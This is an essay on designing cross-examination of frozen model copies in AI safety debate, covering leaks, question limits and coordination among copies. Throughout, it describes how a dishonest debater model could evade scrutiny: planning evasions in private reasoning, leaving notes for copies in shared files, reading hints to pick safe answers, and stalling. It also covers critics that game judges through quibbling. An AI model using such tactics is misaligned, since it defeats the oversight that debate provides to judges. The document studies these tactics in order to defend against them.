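Even a perfect snapshot may not contain an answer to the examiner's question. A person who writes "displacement" may not have decided whether air counts until someone asks. There is more reason for doubt with a language model, because it can appear to have made a choice that it never made.

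Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. The user asks the model to think of an object, then asks it yes-or-no questions. At the end, the model names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model sometimes names a different object that fits just as well, which could not happen if it had fixed on one at the start. A classroom activity described in *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) uses the same effect, where the same conversation may end with a lamp or a car. Teachers who watched this asked how the model picks its object at the beginning, and the activity is meant to show them that it doesn't pick one then.

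Shkolnikov tested a similar game on two models with downloadable weights, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The models saw ten numbered options and an instruction to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later which option they had chosen, they gave answers spread over all ten. Every run had the same tokens up to the question, so the runs could not have contained different choices. In another version, the context stated which option was the secret choice, and the models gave that option a probability of about 99.9%. They also recovered the value behind it in all 160 cases.

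A third version gave the most useful result for debate. Shkolnikov let a model pick an option at random, then added that pick to the conversation history. The model then kept to its choice in about 99% of cases. Its explanations also matched whichever option had come up, even though the pick was random. An examiner who asks a copy why it chose a word may likewise get an invented reason.

These games exaggerate the problem for debaters in one respect. All ten answers to "Choose a number" are equally good, whereas the subject of a debate usually makes some readings more plausible than others. *Demystifying the oracle* makes a similar comparison with physics exercises, where the problem makes the correct path far more likely than the alternatives. Copies of A may all say that displacement includes the air simply because the model normally uses the word that way.

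For cross-examination, such a default is good enough. The 2019 team defined meaning by what the snapshot would answer, so separate copies need only agree and give answers that don't depend on the branch under debate, whether or not the model had decided on that meaning earlier. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) takes a similarly practical approach and studies when a model's preference among a fixed set of answers becomes stable, whether or not the preferred answer is correct. An experimenter with access to the weights can see how settled the meaning is by reading the probabilities of "ice and air" and "only ice" directly, without sampling many copies.

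Contradictory answers from the copies are harder to interpret. A dishonest debater may have left the meaning open so that it could choose later, but an honest one may never have considered the distinction. The examiner should therefore have to show that the argument depends on the difference. If the conclusion holds under both readings, the contradiction is harmless. The wording of the question can also cause the copies to disagree, because its tokens change the state from which each copy answers. The examiner can check for this by asking again with the two options in the opposite order.

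### Keeping, dropping or replacing private reasoning

A debater that settles on a meaning may do so only in its private reasoning. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest existing test of what happens when this reasoning disappears. A model either hosted a game of Hangman or played a patient with a hidden illness who answered questions about symptoms. After four turns, the researchers split the conversation into separate branches, much as an examiner would question separate copies. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word or illness, and all five candidates fitted the conversation so far. A run counted as consistent if the model had not given its secret away before the split and confirmed only the one it had revealed.

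They ran each condition 50 times on four models. The ranges below run from the worst model to the best:

| What the model could read besides the conversation | Hangman, consistent runs | Illness, consistent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| All its earlier private reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| A short private note, rewritten every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

Baldelli and colleagues also prove that the failure in the top row is unavoidable in such games. Suppose the visible letters fit both "jazz" and "fuzz", and the player guesses A. The host should say yes if it chose "jazz" and no if it chose "fuzz". But a model that reads only the public conversation has the same input in both cases, so it gives yes and no with the same probabilities in both and cannot be reliably right in each. The proof applies when the debater privately picked one of several meanings that its public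 words leave open. It does not rule out copies of a debater agreeing on a default meaning.

Keeping the private reasoning is the most faithful option, since the copy then has what its debater had. This helps honest debaters keep their definitions, but it also preserves any plan to deceive, which can help dishonest debaters coordinate with their copies. If A wrote "always say that air counts", its copies will agree, and B can hold A to that meaning. With a more careful plan, A would tell its copies to guess from the question which step B is attacking and answer accordingly. One commenter on the 2020 write-up foresaw a version of this, in which a player writes in its notes that it has no secret word and will pretend to have one.

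Copies that don't receive the reasoning lose such plans, and anyone with the public transcript can repeat the questioning. But an honest debater's copies also lose its definitions. They have to work out what it meant by a word from a statement of perhaps 250 characters, and they may get it wrong in different ways. The Hangman results suggest that this could be common when the choice of meaning was arbitrary, but they are little evidence about words with an obvious reading.

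Operators can avoid much of this by requiring each debater to write short definitions with its statement, before the cut. For entry 3, A might write that displacement means the volume of water pushed aside by the ice and the trapped air together. B can read this before choosing a branch, and every copy will have it, even on an interface that drops private reasoning. Barnes and colleagues proposed something similar for human teams. Team members could write as many notes as they liked about what they meant, and a teammate would later use the notes to answer questions. Both debaters would see the notes, but the judge would not.

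The definitions should be compulsory. When Baldelli and colleagues let models decide for themselves when to rewrite their notes, consistency in Hangman fell to between 12% and 78%. The notes can be brief, since the successful ones were typically under 100 tokens, about a tenth of the length of the saved reasoning. The low scores in the illness task are a reason for caution, but they partly reflect a rule against disclosure that would not apply to debaters, which may openly state what they mean. Qwen3 32B, the weakest model with notes on that task, tended to reveal its illness, which counted as a failure.

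Definitions cannot fully replace the copies, because nobody knows in advance which word will matter. A may define "displacement" carefully but leave "the iceberg" undefined, and the definition may contain another ambiguous word. It is probably best to require definitions, keep the private reasoning where the interface allows it, and use frozen copies for whatever the definitions leave unclear. An experiment could remove the reasoning from some snapshots and measure how often honest and dishonest debaters contradict themselves. Neither Shkolnikov nor Baldelli and colleagues tested debaters, so the size of the effect in a real argument is unknown.

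## Keeping later debate content from the copy

Cutting off a copy's saved context early in the debate keeps later content out of that context, but the examiner's question can still reveal it, because the examiner writes the question after reading everything the copy should not know. Leaks through the question's wording are therefore the hardest to prevent.

### One question, worded two ways

Debater A has argued that the water spills because the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes. Debater B wants to know what A means by "the iceberg's displacement". For this case, Barnes and colleagues wrote a neutral question about whether the phrase refers to the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only to the volume of ice, and they planned for three answers.

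If most of the copies' answers are "only ice", B disputes the inference from displacement to spill. If most are "ice and air", B disputes the claim that displacement increases. If a copy refuses to answer or rejects both options, B rewords the question. If that fails, B shows the judge the refusal.

The neutral question offers both readings of "displacement" and doesn't mention spilling. A copy can infer that the air matters, but not which step is under attack, and either answer leaves one step open to attack. Suppose B had written instead: "You say the water spills because displacement increases. Does displacement include the air?" This asks for the same fact, but its first sentence points to the inference, so a copy arguing to win will answer "ice and air". The question "How can displacement increase once the air has gone?" points to the other step and invites the answer "only ice".

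A copy can also guess the target without any hint. It might reason that opponents usually attack inferences, and so always answer "ice and air". This is harmless if B hasn't chosen a branch yet, because B can see the answer and attack the other step. One commenter on the 2020 write-up worried that a teammate standing in for the copy could predict the rest of the debate and match its answer to the later one. That can work when the branch is predictable and already fixed, which is another reason to question copies before choosing where to recurse.

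### Who gains from a leak

Neutral questions help an examiner expose its opponent. A copy is useful only because it lacks the later debate content, since the current opponent would give a convenient answer without the need to run a copy. Training that rewards winning should therefore teach examiners to keep their questions neutral with little enforcement. A model that has only been prompted to act as examiner has had no such training, and it may mention the disputed step because helpful questions usually include the reason for asking.

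The incentive also depends on one debater's gain always being the other's loss, so that B gains nothing by helping A. If operators also reward both debaters for a shared outcome, such as finishing quickly, B may do better by leaking the convenient answer and ending the dispute.

A dishonest examiner facing a sound argument needs the honest debater's copies to contradict each other. Hints about the later debate, true or false, are a good way to confuse them. For example, the examiner could tell one copy that A has since agreed to count the air and tell another that A has agreed to leave it out. It could also ask about something irrelevant. Another commenter pointed out that a question can be so obscure that an honest debater and its honest teammate would probably answer it differently, like a more sophisticated version of asking whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if no one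 hears it.

Operators can prevent some of this by sending the same question to every copy in a batch and recording its exact wording with the answers. Contradictory questions then cannot be the reason that answers within a batch contradict each other, but B can no longer adjust the wording between copies.

### Leaks outside the wording

When one copy answers several questions, their order and number can reveal what B is targeting. For example, three questions in a row about "displacement" show that B is challenging that word. Using a fresh copy for each question prevents this, as long as operators also remove labels such as "question 7 of 10". The drawback is that B has to make every question self-contained and cannot press a copy that has just evaded a question. If B needs a follow-up, it should go to a copy that has seen only the exchange it follows.

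Follow-ups can also quote later text. If B asks, "In round 4 you said that the air counts. Is that what you meant here?", the copy can see which answer to match. A simple program can reject any question that shares, say, six consecutive words with text from after the cut, unless those words also appear before it. The program will miss paraphrases and sometimes block harmless phrases. B loses little by giving up such quotations, since it can show the judge the copy's answer next to the later statement.

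Assumptions that B supplies in a question can also reveal which answer would be useful. To avoid this, B can ask one copy to assume that the air counts as part of the iceberg and another to assume that it doesn't, but this doubles the number of calls.

Later debate content can reach a copy more directly through shared memory and files. If A keeps notes in a folder and edits them after the cut, a restored copy that opens the folder reads the new version. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that agents dividing up their own work wrote to the same file at the same time and overwrote each other's files. Those agents were meant to cooperate, whereas a dishonest debater could deliberately leave its copies a note about which answer to give. Each copy should therefore get its own folder, restored from the snapshot, and operators should switch off any feature that carries memories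 between conversations. This takes storage and some careful setup. For a debate about a short physics question, operators can avoid the problem by giving the debaters no files.

Tools can expose the copy to later debate content even if nobody changes the snapshot. A search engine may return new pages, including a public log of the debate. Replaying saved results and blocking new searches prevents this, but the copy may then have to answer that it cannot check something, which can look like evasion. A calculator or a fixed collection of documents is safe to keep because the debate doesn't change what it returns.

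Finally, a copy can infer from any question that its statement has attracted attention, however the question is worded. Operators could make questions routine by asking a copy something after every statement, whether or not B needs the answer. A debate with 20 statements would then need at least 20 exchanges, even if B had use for only two. The extra exchanges are probably not worthwhile in most debates, because a copy can't work out which reading of its statement will be safe just from knowing that the statement matters to B.

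### How much information a question can carry

Once operators have closed the other routes, a copy can learn about the later debate only from the question. Information theory can put a numerical limit on how much it learns. Holland and colleagues use conditional mutual information, measured in bits, to calculate how much a judge learns about a hidden fact from a debate. The same measure applies to what a copy learns from a question.

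Let S be the snapshot, D the debate after the cut, q the question and R the copy's reply. The quantity I(D; R | S) is the information that the reply gives about the later debate to someone who already knows the snapshot. The copy produces R from S, q and random sampling, so once the snapshot and question are fixed, the later debate makes no further difference to the reply, and I(D; R | S, q) = 0.

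The information that the question and reply carry together can be split up in two ways:

- I(D; q, R | S) = I(D; q | S) + I(D; R | S, q) = I(D; q | S)
- I(D; q, R | S) = I(D; R | S) + I(D; q | S, R)

The last term cannot be negative, so the reply carries no more information about the later debate than the question does. The question in turn carries no more than the uncertainty about which question will arrive, written H(q | S), and with m possible questions this is at most log₂ m:

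I(D; R | S) ≤ I(D; q | S) ≤ H(q | S) ≤ log₂ m

A menu of 16 questions therefore limits the leak to 4 bits. If one copy sees three questions from the menu in succession, the limit is 12 bits. Separate copies have a limit of 4 bits each and cannot combine this information.

The 2019 rules allowed questions of up to 200 characters. A question of that length, written only in lowercase letters and spaces, can carry at most about 950 bits (there are 27²⁰⁰ possible strings). Questions in ordinary English carry much less because most of those strings are gibberish, but 200 characters are still enough to summarize a dispute.

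Even 4 bits is more than a dishonest copy needs. If B is attacking one of two steps, one bit is enough to identify which, and a fraction of a bit can help. Suppose B is equally likely to attack the inference or the claim, and chooses between two wordings. B uses the first wording 80% of the time when attacking the inference and 20% of the time when attacking the claim. The wording then carries only 0.28 bits about the target, but a copy that relies on it can pick the safe answer 80% of the time.

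A short menu therefore doesn't guarantee safety. The aim is to reduce I(D; q | S), which is zero if the course of the debate doesn't change how likely B is to ask each question. A menu makes this easier to arrange and to check.

### Menus, neutral rewriting and free text

A menu might include "Does this word mean the same thing each time you use it?" and "Does this range include its endpoints?" Entries with blanks, such as "Does ___ include ___?", are more flexible, but each blank raises the limit on how much information B's choice can carry. Choosing among 16 entries carries at most 4 bits, and filling one blank with any word from a 32-word statement adds at most 5 more. If B may write anything in the blank, the menu offers little more protection than free text.

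If a menu has no blanks, operators could ask all 16 questions immediately after each statement and store the answers. The later debate could not leak into those answers because it would not exist yet. Operators would have to generate 16 answers for every statement, though, and most would go unused. The bigger drawback of menus is that their designers have to foresee what will matter, and a general menu is unlikely to include a question about the air in an iceberg.

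Neutral rewriting keeps more of the examiner's precision. A separate model reads the snapshot's public text and B's draft question, but none of the later debate. It rewrites the question to remove B's reason for asking and present the possible answers evenly. It should reduce the draft about the water spilling to the question of whether displacement includes the air. Barnes and Christiano gave a similar role in their experiments to a person called the "question-definer", who told debaters what the wording of the physics problem meant without seeing the debate or the answer.

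A rewriter working this way cannot add information about the later debate, but it may fail to remove a hint. It may also change the question, for example by replacing "volume below the waterline" with "size". B should be allowed to reject a bad version, but only once, because with unlimited rejections B could keep requesting new versions until one contained a useful hint.

In a stricter version, B only points to a word, and the neutral model writes the question from the text before the cut. For a 32-word statement, this limits the leak to 5 bits. But a neutral model that knows no more physics than the judge may not realize that the air is what matters.

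| Method | Most that one question can leak | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Menu of 16, no blanks | 4 bits | Misses distinctions that nobody foresaw |
| Menu of 16, one blank filled from 32 words | 9 bits | Still restricts what B can ask |
| B points to one of 32 words, neutral model writes | 5 bits | May ask about the wrong distinction |
| Neutral model rewrites B's draft | No useful fixed limit | One extra call; may keep hints or change the meaning |
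| Free text, 200 characters | About 950 bits | B may reveal the target |

For a first experiment, rewriting B's draft seems the best compromise. Experimenters should also give the original draft to separate copies to see whether rewriting makes a difference. This advice is based on reasoning, not on a comparison of the methods.

### Copies that agree without communicating

Copies of one model often give the same answer without communicating. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models open questions, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. When matching answers were rewarded, independent copies of the same model matched 72% of the time, compared with 31% for pairs of people. When different answers were rewarded, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. Telling a model that the other player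 was an identical copy had little effect on average.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found similar strengths and weaknesses in one-round games between copies. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of seven kinds of two-player game. The researchers rotated the labels of the actions so that copies could not appear to coordinate just by habitually picking the first option. Several smaller models did very badly when the two copies had to choose different actions.

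This kind of agreement is useful when it reflects a settled meaning, but training also rewards matching evasions. The copies may all learn to reply that the question rests on a false distinction, or to look for hints about the target and answer accordingly. If B then sends ten copies the same question that hints at the target, all ten say "ice and air", and B has no contradiction to show the judge.

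B can expose hint-following by asking five copies a question that hints at the inference and another five a question that hints at the claim. If the debater had a settled meaning, its copies should answer both questions the same way. This doubles the number of answers needed. A dishonest examiner could also use misleading hints to confuse honest copies, so training should include honest debaters who face them.

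When the questions are yes-or-no, copies can most easily coordinate an evasion by all answering "yes". A commenter on the 2020 write-up suggested randomly reversing the question. One copy would be asked "Does displacement include the air?" and another "Does displacement exclude the air?", so two answers of "yes" would contradict each other. This works only for questions with a clear opposite.

### Rock-paper-scissors in teams

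Barnes and colleagues suspected that cross-examination has no equilibrium. They illustrated this with a game of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of copies, in which teammates must make the same move but cannot coordinate in secret.

A calculation confirms the suspicion for the toy game. Suppose a team loses if its members fail to match and the other team's members match, and the game is a draw if both teams fail to match. Teammates choose independently, playing rock, paper and scissors with the same probabilities r, p and s. They match with probability r² + p² + s², which is only 1/3 if each choice is equally likely.

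A team that always plays rock does much better against opponents who choose evenly. The opponents fail to match two times out of three, and the remaining games split equally between a win, a draw and a loss, so the rock team wins seven games in nine, draws one and loses one. But the opponents can then win every game by always playing paper.

No other mixture solves the problem. A team's average score, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, is a weighted sum of r², p² and s², minus a number that depends only on its opponents. The weight on rock is 1, plus the chance that the opponents match on scissors, minus the chance that they match on paper, and the other weights follow the same pattern. No weight can be negative and at least one is positive, so the team's best reply is always to put all its probability on a single move. Each move loses to another, so the game has no equilibrium.

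*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) describes a similar problem for a forgetful soccer player taking a penalty. The player chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before kicking, having forgotten the first choice. The shot works only if the two choices match. There is again no equilibrium if the player randomizes separately each time. An equilibrium does exist if both choices can depend on the same random signal, because the player can then go left both times or right both times with equal probability. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats such players as equivalent to teams whose members cannot communicate during play.

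This suggests that operators could fix the problem in debate by giving a debater a secret random number before it makes its statement and saving that number in the snapshot. The debater's copies can all use the number to choose the same meaning, and the opponent cannot predict their choice as long as the number stays secret. The coin flips between copies do not need this secrecy. In rock-paper-scissors, giving each team a secret number restores the ordinary two-player game, where choosing each move with equal probability is an equilibrium.

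A snapshot that includes private reasoning already works in much the same way, because the copies can read what their debater decided and the opponent cannot. The concern is therefore most serious for copies restored without that reasoning. A secret also helps a dishonest debater coordinate with its copies, but it does little to protect the debater from questioning, since B can ask a copy which meaning the debater chose.

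*The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) treats every player as a separate decision maker. Under that assumption, choosing evenly becomes an equilibrium in the toy game, because no player can gain by changing alone. But this gives little reassurance about training, because copies share weights, so an update that makes one copy favor rock makes its teammate favor rock too.

Models may never get close to an even mixture. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) found that models without a randomizing tool play nearly fixed strategies in a game that requires unpredictability. With the tool, they followed prescribed probabilities closely but did not reliably choose the right ones themselves. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), models trained to be helpful and safe were also more predictable at rock-paper-scissors than the base models they came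 from. Debaters may therefore settle on one convenient reading until examiners learn to exploit it, then switch to another. If they switch repeatedly during training and the judge's verdicts become no more accurate, that would be a sign of the instability the 2019 team feared.

### Proposed tests for leaks

The following tests are proposals. The simplest is to ask a frozen copy and a copy with the full transcript the same question. Different answers suggest that the cut is keeping some later content from the frozen copy. Identical answers are ambiguous, because the question may have leaked the target or the debater may have meant the same thing throughout.

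To tell these apart, operators can run the debate twice from the cut. In one run B attacks the inference and in the other it attacks the claim, and B writes its own question each time. Operators then compare many answers from each kind of copy:

| Does the full-transcript copy's answer change with the target? | Does the frozen copy's answer change? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The cut is working |
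| Yes | Yes | The target is leaking, probably through the question |
| No | No | The debater has a settled meaning, or the copies share an evasion |
| No | Yes | The wording confuses the frozen copy, or the setup has a fault |

Barnes and colleagues designed a related test for human teams but had not tried it. A debater's partner would read the whole debate and two answers to the same question, then guess which answer came from someone who had seen only the earlier part. A correct guess would win the debate. One commenter objected that a team expecting to lose should always demand this test, because a blind guess succeeds half the time. In debates between models, a third model can do the guessing. Operators should use its results to measure leaks across many debates, not to decide who wins.

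Another test looks for leaks in the question before any copy answers it. A third model reads the statement and the question, then guesses which step is under attack. It should also guess from the statement alone, because some steps are obvious targets even without the question. If two steps are equally likely, blind guessing gets 60 or more right out of 100 only about 3% of the time. If the model is right 80% of the time in that case, the questions leak at least 0.28 bits each, on average, about which step is under attack.

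The guesser should be the same model as the debater and have the same snapshot, since it may otherwise miss hints that a copy would notice. Operators can check its sensitivity by planting obvious hints in some questions. They should periodically retrain it on debates where they know the target, because debaters may learn to use new cues.

The guessing test needs only one or two short calls per question, so operators could run it on every question and block those that reveal the target. Some fair questions would fail, for example when the ambiguous word appears in only one step. Running a debate twice takes much more compute and makes sense only for a sample.

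## Limits on the number of questions and the length of answers

An examiner can misuse even a perfectly neutral question by repeating it until some copy gives a careless answer. The 2019 rules from Barnes and colleagues set these limits:

| Item | Limit |
|---|---|
| Argument: two to four claims, plus the claim or objection they support | 250 characters in total |
| All of a debater's objections to the other side's argument | 250 characters in total |
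| Question to a frozen copy | 200 characters |
| The copy's answer | 200 characters |
| Times the examiner may ask the question | "a moderate number", such as 10 |
| Answer that the judge reads | Whichever one the examiner picks |

The character limits keep debates short for the judge, who had at most ten minutes to read a debate and decide. If both debaters use their full allowance for arguments and objections, a round is 1,000 characters long, or roughly 170 English words. Printing one question with all ten answers could take 2,200 characters, more than two such rounds, so it makes sense to show only one answer.

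Repeating the question guards against the chance that a single copy gives the answer that suits its debater. The examiner may choose which answer to use because, in the long-computation proof, one contradictory answer is enough to expose a false step.

Under the detailed rules, an exchange replaces the examiner's own argument for that round. One answer is enough to contradict the opponent's public statements. But showing that two copies contradict each other takes two rounds, so an implementation should let the examiner show both answers together.

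### What ten answers can reveal

Suppose "the iceberg's displacement" has two readings, and each copy independently gives the first with probability p and the second otherwise. The examiner sees both readings unless all n copies give the first or all give the second, so the chance of seeing both is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| p | 3 copies | 10 copies | 30 copies | Copies needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
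| 0.5 | 75% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | 6 |
| 0.9 | 27% | 65% | 96% | 29 |
| 0.99 | 3% | 10% | 26% | 299 |

A debater whose copies agree 99% of the time has in effect committed to a meaning, so the low figures in the bottom row are not a problem.

Ten copies also work well for values of p in between. At p = 0.9, the more common answer among the ten is the debater's usual reading 99.8% of the time. At p = 0.6, the copies split evenly or mostly give the other reading in 37% of cases, but both readings turn up 99.4% of the time, so the examiner can almost always show a contradiction instead.

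Catching a debater that later changes its answer takes fewer copies. If copies answer "only ice" 90% of the time and the debater later says that the air counts, at least one of three copies will answer "only ice" in 99.9% of cases. An examiner could therefore start with three copies and question more only if they disagree. The snapshot doesn't expire, so the examiner can still question the other seven later.

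### What ten answers cost an honest debater

The same arithmetic puts an honest debater at a disadvantage if its copies sometimes misread a question. If they misread 5% of questions, the chance of at least one wrong answer in ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. The examiner can show that answer and leave out the other nine.

The 2019 limit also applies to each question separately, so an examiner that rewords its question gets ten more answers. With five wordings, the chance of at least one slip rises to 92%. In a debate with 20 statements and ten answers about each, an honest debater would need a slip rate below about 1 in 3,900 to keep the chance of any slip under 5%. Many slips would be harmless because the argument doesn't depend on them, but a judge who knows little about the subject may not realize this.

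Operators could stop the examiner from choosing which answer is shown. The next table gives the chance that the answer shown contradicts what the debater says publicly, for debaters whose copies contradict it at three different rates. The figures assume ten copies, with ties broken at random.

| Answer shown to the judge | 5% of copies contradict | 30% contradict | 50% contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
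| The examiner's pick | 40% | 97% | 99.9% |
| One at random | 5% | 30% | 50% |
| The most common | 0.003% | 10% | 50% |

Showing the most common answer protects honest debaters almost completely, but a debater whose copies contradict it three times in ten usually goes unpenalized. Showing a random answer penalizes inconsistency in proportion to how often it occurs. This suits training, where rewards average out over many debates, but it is a poor way to decide a single debate.

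The judge learns more if the examiner discloses how many questions it asked and how many answers were contradictory. Suppose the judge must decide whether a contradictory answer came from an honest debater that slips 5% of the time or from an undecided one that contradicts itself half the time. If the judge believes the examiner asked only once, the answer favors "undecided" by 10 to 1. Once the judge learns that the examiner picked it from ten answers, the ratio drops to 2.5 to 1. If the judge also knows how many of the ten were contradictory, one favors an honest slip by about 32 to 1, while five favor an undecided debater by about 4,000 to 1.

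The best arrangement is probably to disclose how many copies gave each answer, with one randomly chosen example of each, provided the judge can understand the counts. Operators should also limit the examiner to, say, ten answers per statement, however many wordings the examiner tries. This recommendation is based on arithmetic, since nobody has compared these options in debates.

Choosing examples at random also prevents the examiner from sending hidden messages, of the kind that Holland and colleagues studied, through its choice of examples. An examiner choosing among ten different answers could convey up to log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits of information that the judge didn't ask for.

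An examiner may lose little if it can't choose among several answers. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, studied the effect of picking the best of several outputs. On programming problems, picking the solution that a weak judge rated highest raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy, in some settings with only ten candidates. Adding a critic removed this effect, but picking the most damaging of ten critiques gave almost the same accuracy as using an unselected one. The comparison is loose because a frozen copy's answers come from the opponent, which has no incentive to help the examiner.

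### How long an answer should be

A limit of 200 characters allows about 33 words. "It means the displacement of the ice" fits easily, but it leaves open whether displacement is a volume or the effect of the iceberg's weight. A longer answer could settle this, but it would also give the debater more room for qualifications to fall back on later. Even a short answer can be evasive, such as "The ice, which for most purposes includes whatever it encloses", which is only 62 characters long.

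The best current evidence on length comes from experiments with critics rather than frozen copies. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on critiques and rebuttals, and penalized the excess proportionally. Without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long answers. At 150 words, the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, but solution accuracy held steady.

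The team also thought the limits kept critics from explaining subtle errors properly. The limits applied only to the visible text, so the critic could reason privately at any length. It makes sense to limit frozen copies in the same way, since they may need to think for a while before they can answer briefly.

The 2019 rules let debaters save space by numbering a piece of text and then referring to it by number, as in "(3) implies (4) displaces more water than (5)". The judge could trust that each number stood for exactly the original words. A copy could use a number to refer to a definition without paraphrasing it, but this wouldn't remove any ambiguity in the original wording.

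A good format for most questions would be a choice between stated options, followed by an explanation of up to 200 characters. Operators can count the choices automatically, and the explanation lets an honest copy say that an option is misleading. If an answer is too long, the copy should get one chance to shorten it, because cutting it off could remove a crucial "not" or "unless".

### Yes-or-no questions

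One commenter on the 2020 write-up proposed using only yes-or-no questions in the version for human teams. The examiner's opponent and the opponent's teammate would both answer, and the examiner would win outright if they disagreed. A simple program can compare yes-or-no answers, but if one player says "dog" and the other "canine", somebody has to decide whether the difference matters.

Each yes-or-no answer reveals very little. For example, "the iceberg's displacement" has at least six readings (two for "the iceberg" times three for "displacement"), and picking out one takes at least three answers.

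A debater could also defeat the test by always answering "yes". One reply suggested preventing this by wording the question so that "yes" helps the examiner's case, but randomly reversing questions is more systematic. If each of n copies gets the original or the reversed question with equal probability, a debater that always answers "yes" goes undetected only when every copy gets the same version, which happens half the time with two copies and 0.2% of the time with ten. Sending each version to exactly five of the ten copies would catch it every time.

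Reversed questions can also make honest models contradict themselves, because models can lose track of a negation. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked models 350 logic questions and then reversed versions of them. The models got both versions right in 92.3% to 99.1% of cases, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. With double negatives, such as "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?", the range fell to 84.6% to 98.0%.

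If honest copies made errors independently in 1% to 8% of their answers, ten answers would include at least one error in 10% to 57% of cases. But Gu and Chen took only one answer per question, so the errors may instead be concentrated in a few questions that every copy would get wrong.

They also found that more reasoning can produce more answers that look evasive. On 250 questions involving words such as "all" and "some", GPT-5.4 wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" 5 times without reasoning and 119 times with high reasoning effort. An honest copy with a "neither" option might overuse it in the same way.

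Other experiments found stronger biases, mostly in smaller or older models:

- Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models and found that most favored either "yes" or "no" regardless of the logic. Changing how a question expressed negation, for example from "incorrect" to "not correct", shifted accuracy by up to 64 percentage points.
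- Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, turned neutral questions about legal texts, such as whether a clause was "valid" or "void", into yes-or-no questions. In English, this made five models choose the negative answer 31% to 203% more often. Four of the five still leaned toward "no" when asked whether they disagreed, where "no" meant agreement.
- *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports that models changed an originally correct answer in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases after the question was negated.

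A debater's habitual answer could therefore as easily be "no". Questions that name both readings, like the neutral one about the ice and the air, avoid most of these problems if half the copies get the options in the opposite order. A debater that always picks the first option will then contradict itself, and honest copies don't have to interpret a negation.

### Questions about earlier answers

The 2019 rules set no separate limit on the length of a chain of follow-up questions. Follow-ups are useful when an answer is ambiguous. For example, if a copy says that displacement means "the displacement of the ice", the examiner can ask whether that is a volume or a weight.

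The number of answers grows quickly if the examiner follows up on all of them. If ten copies answer each question, following up on every answer produces 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 answers over three levels, while following up on only one answer per level produces 30. Arcadia Alignment saw similar growth when it sampled 50 solutions per problem, 50 critiques per solution and 20 rebuttals per critique, which took about 52,500 calls to the debating model per problem.

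One follow-up is a reasonable limit for a first experiment, and its answers should count toward the ten for the original statement. A copy that introduces another vague term in its second answer is probably evading the question, and the examiner can show both answers to the judge. One follow-up will sometimes be too few for a complicated statement, but the examiner can then ask a new question about the statement itself.

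### Stalling and charging for questions

A debater that expects to lose may try to prevent a decision. Barnes and colleagues worried that cross-examination might give a dishonest debater new ways to delay the debate or confuse the judge. In the 2020 update, Barnes and Christiano describe a related tactic called looping. If a random draw decides which debater chooses the next branch, a dishonest debater can keep asking the same question and return to it whenever it wins the draw.

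To fix this, the researchers made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose a branch. After each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to do so. If neither is, the debate ends. If only one is, it gives up the points and chooses. If both are, a random draw decides between them.

Operators could similarly deduct points for questions. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and each answer deducts 0.005, so ten answers deduct 0.05. An examiner whose question would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 90% has an expected gain of 0.40, far more than the deduction. An examiner looking for a slip in an honest argument has a 40% chance of finding one in ten answers at the 5% slip rate. If a slip changes the verdict one time in ten, the expected gain is only 0.04, which is less than the deduction, so the question isn't worth asking. These figures are illustrative, and operators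 would have to measure the real ones before setting the deduction.

Debaters must be able to score below zero. Otherwise, a debater that expects to score zero would lose nothing by asking questions, and that debater is the most likely to stall.

The fee for asking a question should be small, and it should be discarded rather than given to the opponent. Giving it to the opponent would keep one side's gain equal to the other's loss, but a debater could then earn fees by making vague statements that its opponent has to ask about.

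Any penalty per question low enough for honest examiners would still leave some fishing worthwhile. A commenter on the 2020 write-up argued that someone who makes a spurious challenge should have only an "epsilon chance of winning" with it, meaning almost none. To get closer to that, operators could require the examiner to write down which step each possible answer would let it attack before it asks the question. The copy would not see this note. A question about whether a falling tree makes a sound would fail this check, because neither answer affects the case for a spill.

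The check is probably useful, because training can reward quibbling. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one of the critic's two main strategies was to raise doubtful ambiguities in the problem, such as whether numbers should be real or complex. This strategy won some of the judge's eight votes, but rarely a majority.

### Time limits in human debate

Competitive debaters have dealt with similar problems for decades. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, posted in May 2026, recommends borrowing from American policy debate, in which two teams of two argue over a proposal. In high-school debates, each of the four speakers gives an eight-minute opening speech, is cross-examined for three minutes, and later gives a five-minute rebuttal. Questioning takes up 12 of the debate's 64 minutes.

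This format limits the total time for questions, and the questioner decides whether to ask many short ones or a few long ones. Operators could likewise limit the total number of characters in the examiner's questions instead of the number of questions. They would still need to limit the length of each answer, because a witness can use up the questioner's time with long answers.

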